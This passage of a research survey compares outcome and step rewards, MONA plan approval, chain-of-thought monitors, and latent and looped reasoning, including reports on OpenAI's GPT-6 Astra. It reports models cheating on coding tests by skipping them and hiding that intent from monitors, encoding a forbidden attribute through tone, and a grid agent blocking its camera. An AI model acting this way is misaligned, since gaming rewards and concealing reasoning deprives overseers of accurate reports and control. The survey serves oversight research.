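| School mathematics, Qwen3-0.6B | Outcome only | 76.0% | 62.1% |
| School mathematics, Qwen3-0.6B | Outcome and steps | 76.3% | 88.9% |

Step rewards had almost no effect on accuracy but greatly affected the reasoning. Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards alone improved the second chess model's moves but made its reasoning much worse. The model was consistent 97.8% of the time before this training, and afterward it contradicted its own analysis in nearly 70% of positions.

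This is encouraging for oversight, but Kim and colleagues measured whether the claims were true and agreed with the answer, not whether they caused the answer.

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) also used school mathematics. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model and compared its steps with those in a reference solution. Its accuracy was 63.7% with process rewards alone and 53.8% with outcome rewards alone. The model was weaker than the one Kim and colleagues used on the same test, so detailed feedback may help most when a model rarely succeeds by itself.

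However, the process-only model's reasoning was worse, contrary to the paper's abstract. Palandye and colleagues examined 45 questions in detail and found that its reasoning was valid on 22% of them, compared with 40% for the outcome-only model. The process-only model also wrote long, repetitive solutions and sometimes contradicted itself. Rewarding each step separately can produce solutions in which many steps look right but the argument as a whole is invalid.

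### Mixing the two signals

Adding a small outcome reward fixed much of this. When Palandye and colleagues gave 90% of the weight to steps and 10% to the outcome, accuracy fell only slightly, to 61.1%, while the share of valid solutions rose to 60%. But with the weights reversed, accuracy was 49.3%, lower than with the outcome reward alone.

The best balance varies between tasks. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model scored highest on AIME 2025, at 63.3, with 30% of the weight on the process. It scored 51.7 with either 10% or 50%, and 33.4 with 70%. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reports that mixing process and outcome rewards gave higher accuracy than outcome rewards alone in four of six settings. The mixture also made models much better at consulting the right specialist agents and finding relevant evidence.

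Step rewards can also reduce the number of training examples a developer needs. *Process vs. Outcome Reward* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to search for documents and answer questions from them. The model was rewarded for its queries and its choice of evidence, and with 5,000 examples it outperformed a system trained on 90,000 with outcome rewards only. But each of the 5,000 examples contained more detailed feedback, so the total cost probably fell by less than a factor of eighteen.

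Outcome rewards can even produce a good step checker. Fan and colleagues had a model read a finished solution, think about it, label each step as right or wrong, and then judge whether the whole solution was correct. The reward depended only on that last judgement. Training on 3,200 examples raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 on a test of finding the first wrong step. A larger reward model trained on human step labels scored 56.5.

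Their explanation is that checking the steps helps the model judge the whole. They put this in terms of information:

I(Z; Y | X) ≥ H(D | X) − h(e) − H(D | Y, X)

The left side is the amount of information in the written thought Z about the correct step labels Y, beyond what the model's initial impression X provides. On the right, H(D | X) is the uncertainty about the verdict D before the model thinks, and h(e) is the uncertainty corresponding to its error rate e after thinking. The last term is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain if the model also knew which steps were valid. If the problem is hard to judge from the initial impression, the model usually judges it correctly after thinking, and valid steps go with correct answers, then the thought must contain information about which steps are valid.

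This fails in cases like the cancelled sixes, where the answer was right despite an invalid step. The link is also weaker in tasks where an agent uses tools over many turns, and the same training raised the average score for finding the first error there only from 43.7 to 49.1. In mathematics, at least, a developer can use outcomes to train a step checker without paying for hundreds of thousands of human labels.

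### Cheating that passes the tests

Accuracy is only part of the comparison, since outcome rewards encourage whatever produces a good result, including cheating. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a 2025 OpenAI study by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes such cheating by one of the company's most advanced models while it was being trained to write code. The model earned rewards when its code passed a set of tests, and it learned to end the program before all the tests had run or make the system skip them. Both tricks spread to nearly all the training tasks before staff fixed the bugs that allowed them.

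In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought had made a general argument against this kind of training. They proposed that developers supervise the steps a system takes and rely less on rewarding its results. People can then judge whether each step makes sense, even when they cannot reliably judge the final result.

Step checking alone does not provide this protection. A model can take many steps that are individually acceptable but add up to cheating, and ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this when the later reward is large enough.

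### MONA and plan approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a version of plan approval at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learns to choose the action at step t that maximises the expected value of

r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

so an early action earns credit for rewards that arrive much later. MONA replaces all the later rewards with an overseer's opinion of the action:

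r_t + approval_t

The model can still learn long plans, because the overseer can approve an action for its future usefulness. But the model gains nothing from preparing a trick that will work later unless the overseer thinks the preparation is a good idea. This holds even if the overseer doesn't recognise the trick, as long as the overseer sees no reason to reward the steps leading up to it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings:

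- **Writing code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote its own tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by poor code. The MONA model earned less reward in training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- **Judging loans.** The model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text. The experimenters arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model described applicants more or less favourably according to nationality, and used that tone in its decision. The MONA model did not, and its score was about the highest possible without using nationality.
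- **Pushing blocks.** In a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw this happen. An agent trained to plan far ahead blocked the camera and pushed in a second block for extra reward. The MONA agent pushed in one block.

In the coding and loan experiments, both methods used the same step rewards. Ordinary training still led to cheating because it also gave the model credit at the first step for the reward at the second. MONA protects against this by crediting each step only with its own reward.

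For the same reason, the approval must not depend on the actual outcome. In another version of the loan experiment, the team let a frozen model finish the task and used its result as the approval. The model being trained soon learned again to pass on nationality through the tone of its summary. Monte Carlo scoring works similarly, so it would not give MONA's protection even if it needed no more compute than outcome rewards.

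MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as hard-coding the expected test answers. A model can also learn to flatter or mislead the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for future models whose strategies people may be unable to evaluate, and they do not recommend it for current systems.

MONA also limits performance, because a model trained this way will rarely learn a strategy whose value its overseer cannot see. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved that move in advance. A MONA model can still be better than people at carrying out and combining good ideas.

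Plan approval is close to the kind of human limit that Sutton warned about. In Go, where winning is exactly what the designers want, it is a clear disadvantage. In the coding experiment, the ordinary model earned a higher reward by exploiting a bad measure, and MONA produced more useful code. Whether plan approval is a disadvantage therefore depends on how well the automatic reward matches what the developer wants.

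### Penalising bad thoughts

A developer worried about cheating might instead look for it in the chain of thought. Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, to monitor the model they were training. GPT-4o caught 95% of the instances of the two widespread coding tricks when it could read the chain of thought, but 60% when it could see only the model's actions and outputs.

They then made the monitor's judgement part of the reward for a less advanced model. After light training, the model was more capable and did not cheat more than before. With heavier training, however, it went on cheating but learned to leave its intentions out of the chain of thought, which made the monitor much less useful.

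This happened because the tests still rewarded cheating, and the monitor penalised only the cheating it could detect. A model could score well on both by cheating without mentioning it in its chain of thought. Baker and colleagues therefore think developers may need to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought and accept a monitorability tax as a result.

Outcome rewards have an advantage here because they put no direct pressure on what the model writes while it reasons, but they don't guarantee openness. In one of the MONA loan experiments, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so mentioning nationality would have raised the model's reward. The model still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. A penalty for mentioning nationality evidently didn't cause the hiding in that case.

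Developers may already apply some of this pressure. When DeepSeek trained R1 to be harmless, it scored the entire response, including the reasoning. For helpfulness, it scored only the final summary. DeepSeek also added a reward for reasoning in one language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. Rewarding a model for using one language seems much less risky than penalising what it says, because hiding its intentions wouldn't increase the reward.

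### When a program can check the result

In mathematics and similar fields, developers can combine the two approaches by using the outcome as the main reward and adding step checks wherever a program can do them with little compute. The chess and mathematics results suggest that adding these checks reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all. It also adds no compute after training unless the model has learned to write longer solutions. But none of these experiments compares the two rewards over a wide range of compute, so we don't know whether the difference in accuracy would stay small in the largest training runs.

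Outcome rewards lose much of their advantage when results are slow or hard to judge. A program cannot check whether a research plan or a business strategy is good, and the result may take years to arrive. Both outcome rewards for the finished work and process rewards for the plan then depend on human judgement or on a model trained to imitate it, so neither provides the plentiful, easily obtained feedback that let general methods win at Go.

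The choice is hardest when a task has an automatic measure, such as tests passed or profit made, that captures only part of what people want. Ordinary training can find strategies that raise the measure but that no overseer understands. Some of these will be brilliant and others will be cheating, and plan approval makes the model unlikely to learn either kind. If a rival leads because of strategies that overseers would never approve, a developer who relies on plan approval cannot catch up by buying more compute.

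## Written reasoning and latent reasoning

Step checks and chain-of-thought monitors depend on readable steps. Latent reasoning moves those steps out of the text and into the model's internal activations. In tests on small models, it has matched or beaten written reasoning on some tasks and fallen short on others, and researchers can often decode the hidden steps. But some latent designs allow chains of hidden reasoning thousands of times longer than a standard transformer allows.

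### What passes through text

As a transformer processes a token, each layer updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Written and latent designs differ in how they use the hidden state from the last layer.

With written reasoning, the program uses the last hidden state to give each token in the vocabulary a probability, picks one token and feeds it back in at the first layer. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log2(100,000), or about 17 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits.

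Some of the rest survives in the stored keys and values, so much information passes from token to token without appearing in the text. But Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that only higher layers can use a result computed at a given layer. A result can return to the first layer only through the written token, so long reasoning has to pass through text.

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", removes this restriction. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, describe how it works:

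1. A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode.
2. The model picks no token. It feeds its last hidden state straight back in as the next input, and repeats this a set number of times.
3. A second marker switches it back to writing, and it gives its answer.

The model learns the reasoning in the second step from written solutions, although none of that reasoning appears as text. At each stage of training, the program replaces one more written step with one or two hidden states, until no written steps remain. When Hao and colleagues skipped these stages, the model solved 14.4% of a set of school math problems, slightly fewer than a model that answered without reasoning.

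A model with recurrent depth still writes tokens, but it repeats some of its processing inside the network before each one. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) describes a common layout, with a few opening layers, a middle block that runs several times and a few closing layers. Models that ran the middle block two, four and eight times had about 61%, 41% and 31% of the parameters of an ordinary model of the same width.

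Wang and colleagues combine text with feedback. Their full-bandwidth transformer writes a token and then feeds back both the token and the last hidden state:

u_t = (W_H·h_(t−1)) ⊙ σ(W_G·e_t)

Here u_t is the next input, h_(t−1) is the previous hidden state and e_t is the list of numbers that represents the token. W_H and W_G are learned matrices, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and σ maps each number to between 0 and 1. The token therefore sets how much of each part of the hidden state reaches the next input. A reviewer sees an ordinary chain of thought but not the hidden state, which can carry much more information from one step to the next.

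### Opaque serial depth

Suppose that a 100-layer model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Each token can build on the one before, so the model can do up to a million layers of sequential work. But it can do at most 100 of them before the result has to pass through a readable token. The other designs change that second number:

| Design | Sequential layers in total | Longest run without readable text |
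|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Written reasoning, middle 60 layers run three times | 2,200,000 | 220 |
| Written reasoning, all layers run three times | 3,000,000 | 300 |
| Hidden state fed back 10,000 times | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Hidden state fed back alongside 10,000 written tokens | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

A few loops modestly lengthen the hidden run, while feeding hidden states back makes the whole computation opaque. In the last row, the written tokens don't shorten the hidden run, because information can also pass through the hidden channel.

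Counting layers gives only a rough measure, because "layer" has no fixed definition. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) therefore borrows circuit depth from complexity theory. It breaks the computation into simple operations with at most two inputs each, and marks the points where a person could read the result. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between marked points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function.

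A circuit can add n numbers in log2(n) rounds by adding them in pairs. A unit with four inputs therefore takes one round of multiplication, two rounds of addition and one further operation, so its depth is four. Counted this way, Google's Gemma 3 models have a depth of at most 4,490 at 1 billion parameters and 11,662 at 27 billion. These are upper limits because nobody can check every possible circuit for a shallower one.

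The Google DeepMind team also worked out how depth grows, up to a constant factor. L is the number of layers, D is the length of the hidden state, T is the number of tokens, and T_cot is the number of latent reasoning steps.

- **Transformer with written reasoning:** L·(log T + log D)
- **Recurrent layers that a computer cannot run in parallel, such as an LSTM's:** (L + T)·log D
- **Latent chain of thought:** L·T_cot·(log T + log D)

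Doubling the length of the reasoning barely changes the depth in the first case and at least doubles it in the last. If a model can also save hidden states to a memory and work on them again in later conversations, these quantities don't limit the depth.

The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to judge. A developer can test whether people are able to answer questions about the reasoning from the information at that point, or can ask whether training pushed that information towards human language. Redwood Research turns the second idea into a rule. A model's outputs count as readable only if all of the following hold:

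- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- The developer has not added new kinds of output since then, such as hidden states or invented tokens.
- The developer has not changed the model to treat its tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

Coconut fails the second test. For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives the approximation

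depth ≈ L·(4·⌈log2 d⌉ + ⌈log2 S⌉ + 17)

where d is the length of the hidden state, S is the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 100 layers, a hidden state of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. No open model with written reasoning exceeds 17,000. If the same 100-layer model fed back its hidden state 10,000 times, its depth would be about 86 million.

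Depth measures how much hidden reasoning is possible, not how readable the text is. The tokens in a chain of thought count as readable even if reinforcement learning makes them unintelligible.

Some hybrids also look less harmless by this measure than by a simple count of parallel rounds. Redwood Research finds that Kimi K3 has much more depth per layer than ordinary transformers and considers this somewhat concerning. The extra depth probably arises because combining two recurrent updates requires multiplying matrices, which takes several steps in each round. DeepSeek-V4 Pro also scores high, but Redwood Research attributes this to a flaw in the measure, which counts long chains of very small calculations in full.

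### Scores at equal size

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained two small language models to reason in different ways. One method, CODI, trains a single network to solve problems both with written steps and with hidden states. It then brings the hidden state just before the latent answer closer to the corresponding state in the written solution. ProsQA is a set of logic puzzles that require the model to follow a chain of statements such as "every X is a Y".

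| Base model and method | School mathematics | ProsQA | Tokens per mathematics problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, no reasoning | 16.8% | 76.0% | 3 |
| GPT-2 Small, written | 41.6% | 74.2% | 31 |
| GPT-2 Small, Coconut | 33.1% | 98.0% | 9 |
| GPT-2 Small, CODI | 42.2% | 81.6% | 12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, no reasoning | 30.1% | 87.8% | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, written | 59.4% | 95.2% | 30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut | 35.7% | 97.6% | 10 |
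| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 56.0% | 99.0% | 13 |

On mathematics, CODI came close to written reasoning while using less than half as many tokens. Coconut fell further behind on the larger model, though another team got 45.3% using Coconut with the same model.

Latent reasoning appears to clearly outperform written reasoning on ProsQA. Hao and colleagues reported 97.0% for Coconut, their latent reasoning method, and 77.5% for written reasoning. They thought that a hidden state could hold several possible paths at once. In one puzzle, the model first gave the highest probability, 0.33, to a concept on the wrong path. One step later, it gave 0.87 to a concept on a different path, as if it had been exploring both.

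The gains on ProsQA seem to come from the training, which is a simpler explanation than a hidden search. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the latent reasoning short, the models almost always gave the same answers to the logic puzzles, even with no latent steps. They also trained single models to answer with written reasoning, latent reasoning or no reasoning, so that each method had the same training data. Latent reasoning then had almost no advantage over no reasoning on these puzzles. Hao and colleagues' own results also fit this explanation, since a version that went through the same training stages without latent steps scored 95.5%.

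The latent steps do matter on mathematics. Without them, the accuracy of Hao and colleagues' model fell from 34.1% to 21.6%. Written reasoning still did better, at 42.9%.

These results are weak evidence about large models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested Coconut and CODI on a model with 4 billion parameters, which is large for this line of research but small by commercial standards. The tasks also need only a few steps, whereas commercial models often write thousands of tokens. No one has yet tested whether this kind of latent reasoning meets the first condition for comparable scaling, a flat multiplier over several sizes.

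### Loops at equal compute

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) presents a looped model, trained by Jonas Geiping's team, as a proof of concept. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), the model has 3.5 billion parameters, was trained on 800 billion tokens, and improves on reasoning tests with up to 50 loops, at which point it uses as much compute as a 50-billion-parameter model. Each loop adds to the time a user waits. In standard software, it also adds to the key-value cache, so four loops need four times as much cache memory for the looped layers as one loop.

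Whether looping is efficient depends on what researchers hold equal. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) compared four designs at equal training compute, from 5×10^16 to 10^18 FLOPs. Loss fell at about the same rate in all four as compute increased, but the plain looped model had the highest loss. A mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the parameters, had the lowest. Looped models were behind by a roughly constant factor, though the largest budget was a ten-millionth of a modern pretraining run.

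*Parcae* (2026) also held the number of parameters equal. At 140 million and 370 million parameters, looped models scored better than fixed-depth models with the same training compute. The main alternative to looping was to train on more text, and the best results came from increasing looping and training text together.

*How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) also found an advantage for looping. It compared looped models with a scaling law for ordinary models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters. The looped models needed less text and less total training compute to reach the same loss. They were trained on more text than the scaling formula recommends for minimizing training compute. Commercial developers tend to do the same, so this comparison is probably closer to their situation than one that uses the recommended amount.

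Some evidence also suggests that loops help with reasoning in particular. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) trained models that ran a four-layer block up to 12 times and compared them with ordinary models of up to 48 layers. On simple reasoning tasks, the number of loops affected accuracy 1.19 times as strongly as the number of separate layers did.

### A hidden channel beside the text

Latent feedback is hard to train for the same reason as an LSTM, because the computer has to finish one position before it can start the next. Wang and colleagues found an approximation that works on all positions at once:

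1. The model processes the whole text in the ordinary way and produces a hidden state at every position.
2. The program moves each hidden state one position to the right and combines it with the token there.
3. The model processes the whole text again, at all positions at once, using these combined inputs.

A third pass lets information travel one position further. The team trained a one-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, using one pass for 75% of the batches, two for 22% and three for 3%, an average of 1.28 passes per token. In an experiment with 200 billion tokens, a model trained without three-pass batches became unstable when the feedback ran for longer than it had in training.

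The table compares this model with standard transformers after all of them had further training to follow instructions. The full-bandwidth model read each prompt twice, which improved its results.

| Test | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion tokens | Standard, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 68.4 | 71.8 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 46.4 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
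| HumanEval (coding) | 44.9 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (coding) | 40.3 | 41.7 | 41.9 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that their models match or approach standard transformers trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. But because of the extra passes, the 400-billion-token run used as much compute as ordinary training on 512 billion tokens. Matching a standard model trained on 600 billion tokens would therefore reduce compute by a factor of only about 1.2. The results of careful studies of the same optimizers can differ by that much. The advantage is larger when text is scarce.

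When running the finished model, the feedback adds less than 1% to the computation for each token. Before instruction training, the model often wrote a shorter chain of thought when it used the hidden channel, which is consistent with the hidden state carrying intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to write down. The effect was weaker after training on ordinary written solutions. Training the model on its own attempts might make the text shorter again, leaving reviewers less to read.

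However, the model seems to use very little of the hidden depth that its design allows. For four solutions averaging 420 tokens, three parallel passes over the written tokens alone reproduced the stored keys and values to within about 1.2%, and the predicted next token matched 99.88% of the time. If three passes are enough, the hidden reasoning that affects the output is about three passes deep, not hundreds. This makes sense, because the model never had more than three passes in training. Training with longer chains of feedback might teach it to use more.

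Reinforcement learning could provide such training, but it brings back the problem of parallelism. To learn from a finished attempt by another version of the model, the program would have to recompute the hidden states one token at a time. Wang and colleagues propose approximations that again use a few parallel passes, but have not yet tried them in reinforcement learning.

### Which form of reasoning is likely to win

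Latent reasoning is appealing because a token carries little information. In the example above, the hidden state has almost 4,000 times as many bits as a token, so forcing every long calculation through tokens seems wasteful. Hao and colleagues also point out that many tokens in a chain of thought only make the sentences fluent, yet each takes about as much computation as a token at a difficult step. If the long reasoning of commercial models could be shortened as much as CODI shortened its reasoning on mathematics problems, developers could more than halve the number of tokens they generate.

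A latent model can also write, so in principle it can do everything a written-reasoning model can. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gives this as a reason to expect latent reasoning to win eventually. But the argument is about what the best possible model could do, and developers have to choose among models they know how to train.

Written reasoning has a large head start because pretraining data contain many worked arguments in words, and there is no similar collection of hidden states to learn from. Coconut's poor result when trained without written solutions fits this. A model also has to produce emails, essays and code, so if its internal concepts were far from human language, it would have to translate them.

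Training time is another obstacle. Developers rarely let a training run last more than about six months, because better chips and methods keep arriving. A deeper network takes longer to process each batch of text, so it gets through fewer batches in that time, and making the batches larger compensates only up to a point.

Readable reasoning also has commercial value. Customers can use it to find out why a model misunderstood an instruction, and developers can use it to detect misuse and to train models to follow safety rules. It may also help developers make models more capable. A commenter on the same essay suggests that a developer could insert a correction into a chain of thought, let the model continue, and train on the result if it improved.

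Most of these objections apply much more to replacing written reasoning than to adding hidden computation to it. Full-bandwidth and looped transformers both learn from ordinary text, do most of their training in the ordinary way and still produce text that customers can read. One of the essay's objections to latent reasoning was that no such model worked at scale. The full-bandwidth results weaken that objection, although a billion parameters is still small. Large companies are also investing in this research. Hao and colleagues worked at Meta and some of Wang's team at Microsoft, while ByteDance contributed to Zhu, Wang and colleagues' *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025). A mixture of written and latent reasoning is therefore a more likely rival to written reasoning than latent reasoning alone, as OpenAI's reported use of loops in GPT-6 Astra suggests.

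### Reading hidden states

The discussion so far has assumed that latent reasoning is unreadable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this assumption by converting each hidden state into the ten vocabulary tokens it most resembled. One problem was to find how long a woman spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The leading tokens for Coconut's successive hidden states included 30 (the time for the crosswords), then 40 (the time for the sudokus), then 70 (the total).

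They looked for complete solutions of this kind across the mathematics problems, counting numbers from the question as available. They found a correct one in 65% to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly. Solutions taken from unrelated problems turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, so chance alone doesn't explain the matches.

This method requires the reviewer to know the right solution in advance, which is rarely the case, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a second method that proposes a calculation and then tests it. If a hidden state seems to contain 10 × 3 = 30, they change the 10 in the question to another number and check whether the 30 changes as it should. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they could verify a full solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three tests, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three.

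The share of verified solutions was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. This drop is useful as a warning sign, but it also means that the hidden reasoning was hardest to decode when the model had made a mistake. Moving Coconut from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model also cut the share by up to 49 points, while CODI's share changed little. Both methods learn from written solutions, which may be why their hidden states resemble words and numbers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that a model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining might be much harder to decode.

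In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested whether a monitor can tell when a model has relied on a hint, a question closer to oversight. They gave one-billion-parameter models questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is 1020". They counted a model as relying on the hint if it gave the suggested answer only when the hint was present. The monitor saw only the version with the hint and had to judge whether the hint had changed the answer.

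The measure of success was the chance that a monitor gives a higher score to a case where the model relied on a hint than to a case where it didn't. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect monitor would give 1. A probe is a small program that reads the model's internal numbers, here the ones for the answer. In each pair of results, the first is for questions like those used to train the monitor and the second is for a different set of questions.

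| Model and monitor | Mathematics | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, monitor reads the text | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| Written reasoning, probe | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.81 / 0.76 |
| CODI, monitor reads decoded hidden states | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 0.63 |
| CODI, probe | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.74 |

The type of task and the monitor's access to the model's internal numbers mattered more than whether the reasoning was written or latent. Written reasoning helped the monitor in mathematics because models that relied on a hint often contradicted themselves. Their answer disagreed with their last written calculation in 79% of these cases, compared with 4% of other cases. Common-sense questions have many plausible justifications, so the model could write a sensible argument for the suggested answer and show little sign of having used the hint.

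But monitors for latent reasoning lost more accuracy when the questions changed, especially on common-sense questions. They also needed training on labelled examples of the behaviour they were meant to detect. Another language model scored 0.88 by reading the written mathematics, without any such training. Readable text has its clearest advantage when a developer is worried about a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has yet recorded, because there are no labelled examples of it.

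Monitoring was also easier in this experiment than it might be elsewhere, because Ferreira and colleagues had trained the models to rely on hints and the latent reasoning was short. Earlier work had found that models like these can answer the common-sense questions equally well with their latent steps removed, so we can learn little about extended hidden reasoning from monitoring them. Ferreira and colleagues also leave open whether reinforcement learning would teach models to hide such signals from a probe, as it taught OpenAI's model to hide its intentions from a monitor that read its text.

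### The measured monitorability tax

Developers can also make written reasoning easier or harder to monitor without changing the architecture. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures this with 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. They are of three kinds:

- **Intervention.** The researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change affected the model's behaviour.
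- **Process.** Experts list the few valid ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used.
- **Outcome.** The monitor has to predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding test.

In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with actions and final outputs alone. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs caused no serious loss of monitorability, although a much larger run might. But monitorability was very low in a test of whether models were reasoning about how to please the user.

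To test whether model size affects monitoring, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, then gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning. It let each model reason for different lengths of time and compared models that scored equally well on mathematics, science and coding. A small model that reasoned for longer could match the scores of a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token, so more of its reasoning can happen where nobody can read it.

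Here the monitorability tax is the inference compute for the extra reasoning. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 100-billion-parameter model needs about 2×10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens. If a model a quarter of the size needs 8,000 tokens to do equally well, it uses twice as many operations.

A developer willing to pay for twice the compute could also let the large model reason for longer, which would make it more capable. Choosing the small model therefore means giving up the extra ability the large model would have at the same higher running cost. OpenAI describes this loss in ability as small. However, it trained each model only once, and one of the middle sizes did not fit the trend. The tests also resembled the training tasks, and the comparison left out how long users would wait.

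Every model in the study wrote out its reasoning, so the study measured this tax only for moving reasoning from large forward passes into text. The tax for rejecting loops or hidden feedback could be higher or lower.

Developers can also spend extra compute on closer monitoring only when they need it. OpenAI asked its models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and let the monitor read the new chain of thought. This improved monitoring, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's answer, because the models' reasoning revealed more than their answers did.

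## Recurrent depth in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

The looped models described so far are small research systems, but OpenAI reportedly used the same idea in GPT-6 Astra, a leading commercial model. Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI's researchers say the architecture did not cause this, but some outsiders doubt them.

### The report and OpenAI's reply

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, or repeated layers. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) attributes the claim to an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. The technique is commercially attractive because it can make a smaller, cheaper model perform better. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

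Pachocki replied a few hours later that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He called the reporting confused but did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post. Pachocki also wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder, for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture.

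OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes its training data and reinforcement learning but not the network's design. The strongest hint of confirmation comes from Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), which reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the looped design to keep the reasoning legible.

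| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | An unnamed source; OpenAI has not denied it |
| OpenAI limited the loops to keep reasoning legible | The Information, and OpenAI researchers according to Fortune |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki, publicly |
| Astra runs three or four loops | An outside guess based on Pachocki's statement |
| Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, in the system card |

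### Why a few loops resemble extra layers

Suppose GPT-4 had 120 layers (OpenAI has not published the number). A looped model might have 20 opening layers, a middle block of 40 layers that runs four times, and 20 closing layers. It would run 20 + 4 × 40 + 20 = 200 layers in sequence, less than twice GPT-4's depth, but would store parameters for only 80.

An ordinary 200-layer model could do as much hidden work between tokens as Astra, and few people would have objected to OpenAI building one. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* makes this argument by comparing a 32-layer model looped twice with a 64-layer model run once. Its author expects the looped model to be, if anything, slightly easier to monitor, because the repeated layers use the same parameters each time and so can do fewer different things.

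*OpenAI Astra looped transformers* points out that a model with more passes may need fewer written steps, but that making an ordinary model larger has the same effect.

Recurrent depth mainly saves memory. The essay on Astra's architecture discusses an estimate that running a block twice makes a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many parameters. At that rate, a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would match an ordinary one with 10 trillion. The looped model still needs the extra computation.

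### Why critics still objected

Greenblatt's main worry was that OpenAI might easily be able to increase the number of loops. Pachocki's statement would be true even if OpenAI had set that number low and could easily raise it. In the example above, running the middle block 40 times instead of four would raise the depth from 200 layers to 1,640 without adding parameters. An ordinary model cannot gain layers this way after training. The looped model from Geiping's team rarely used 64 loops in training but could still use that many afterwards.

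It is unclear whether using more loops would help a model of Astra's size. A survey of the research that an AI model compiled for *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* found that the number of loops has fallen as looped models have grown. Geiping's 3.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32 loops in training. A later family called Ouro used four, and Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, used two. In another experiment, basic looped models got worse somewhere between three and six loops and failed completely at nine. If large models gain little after the first few loops, developers have no reason to add hundreds.

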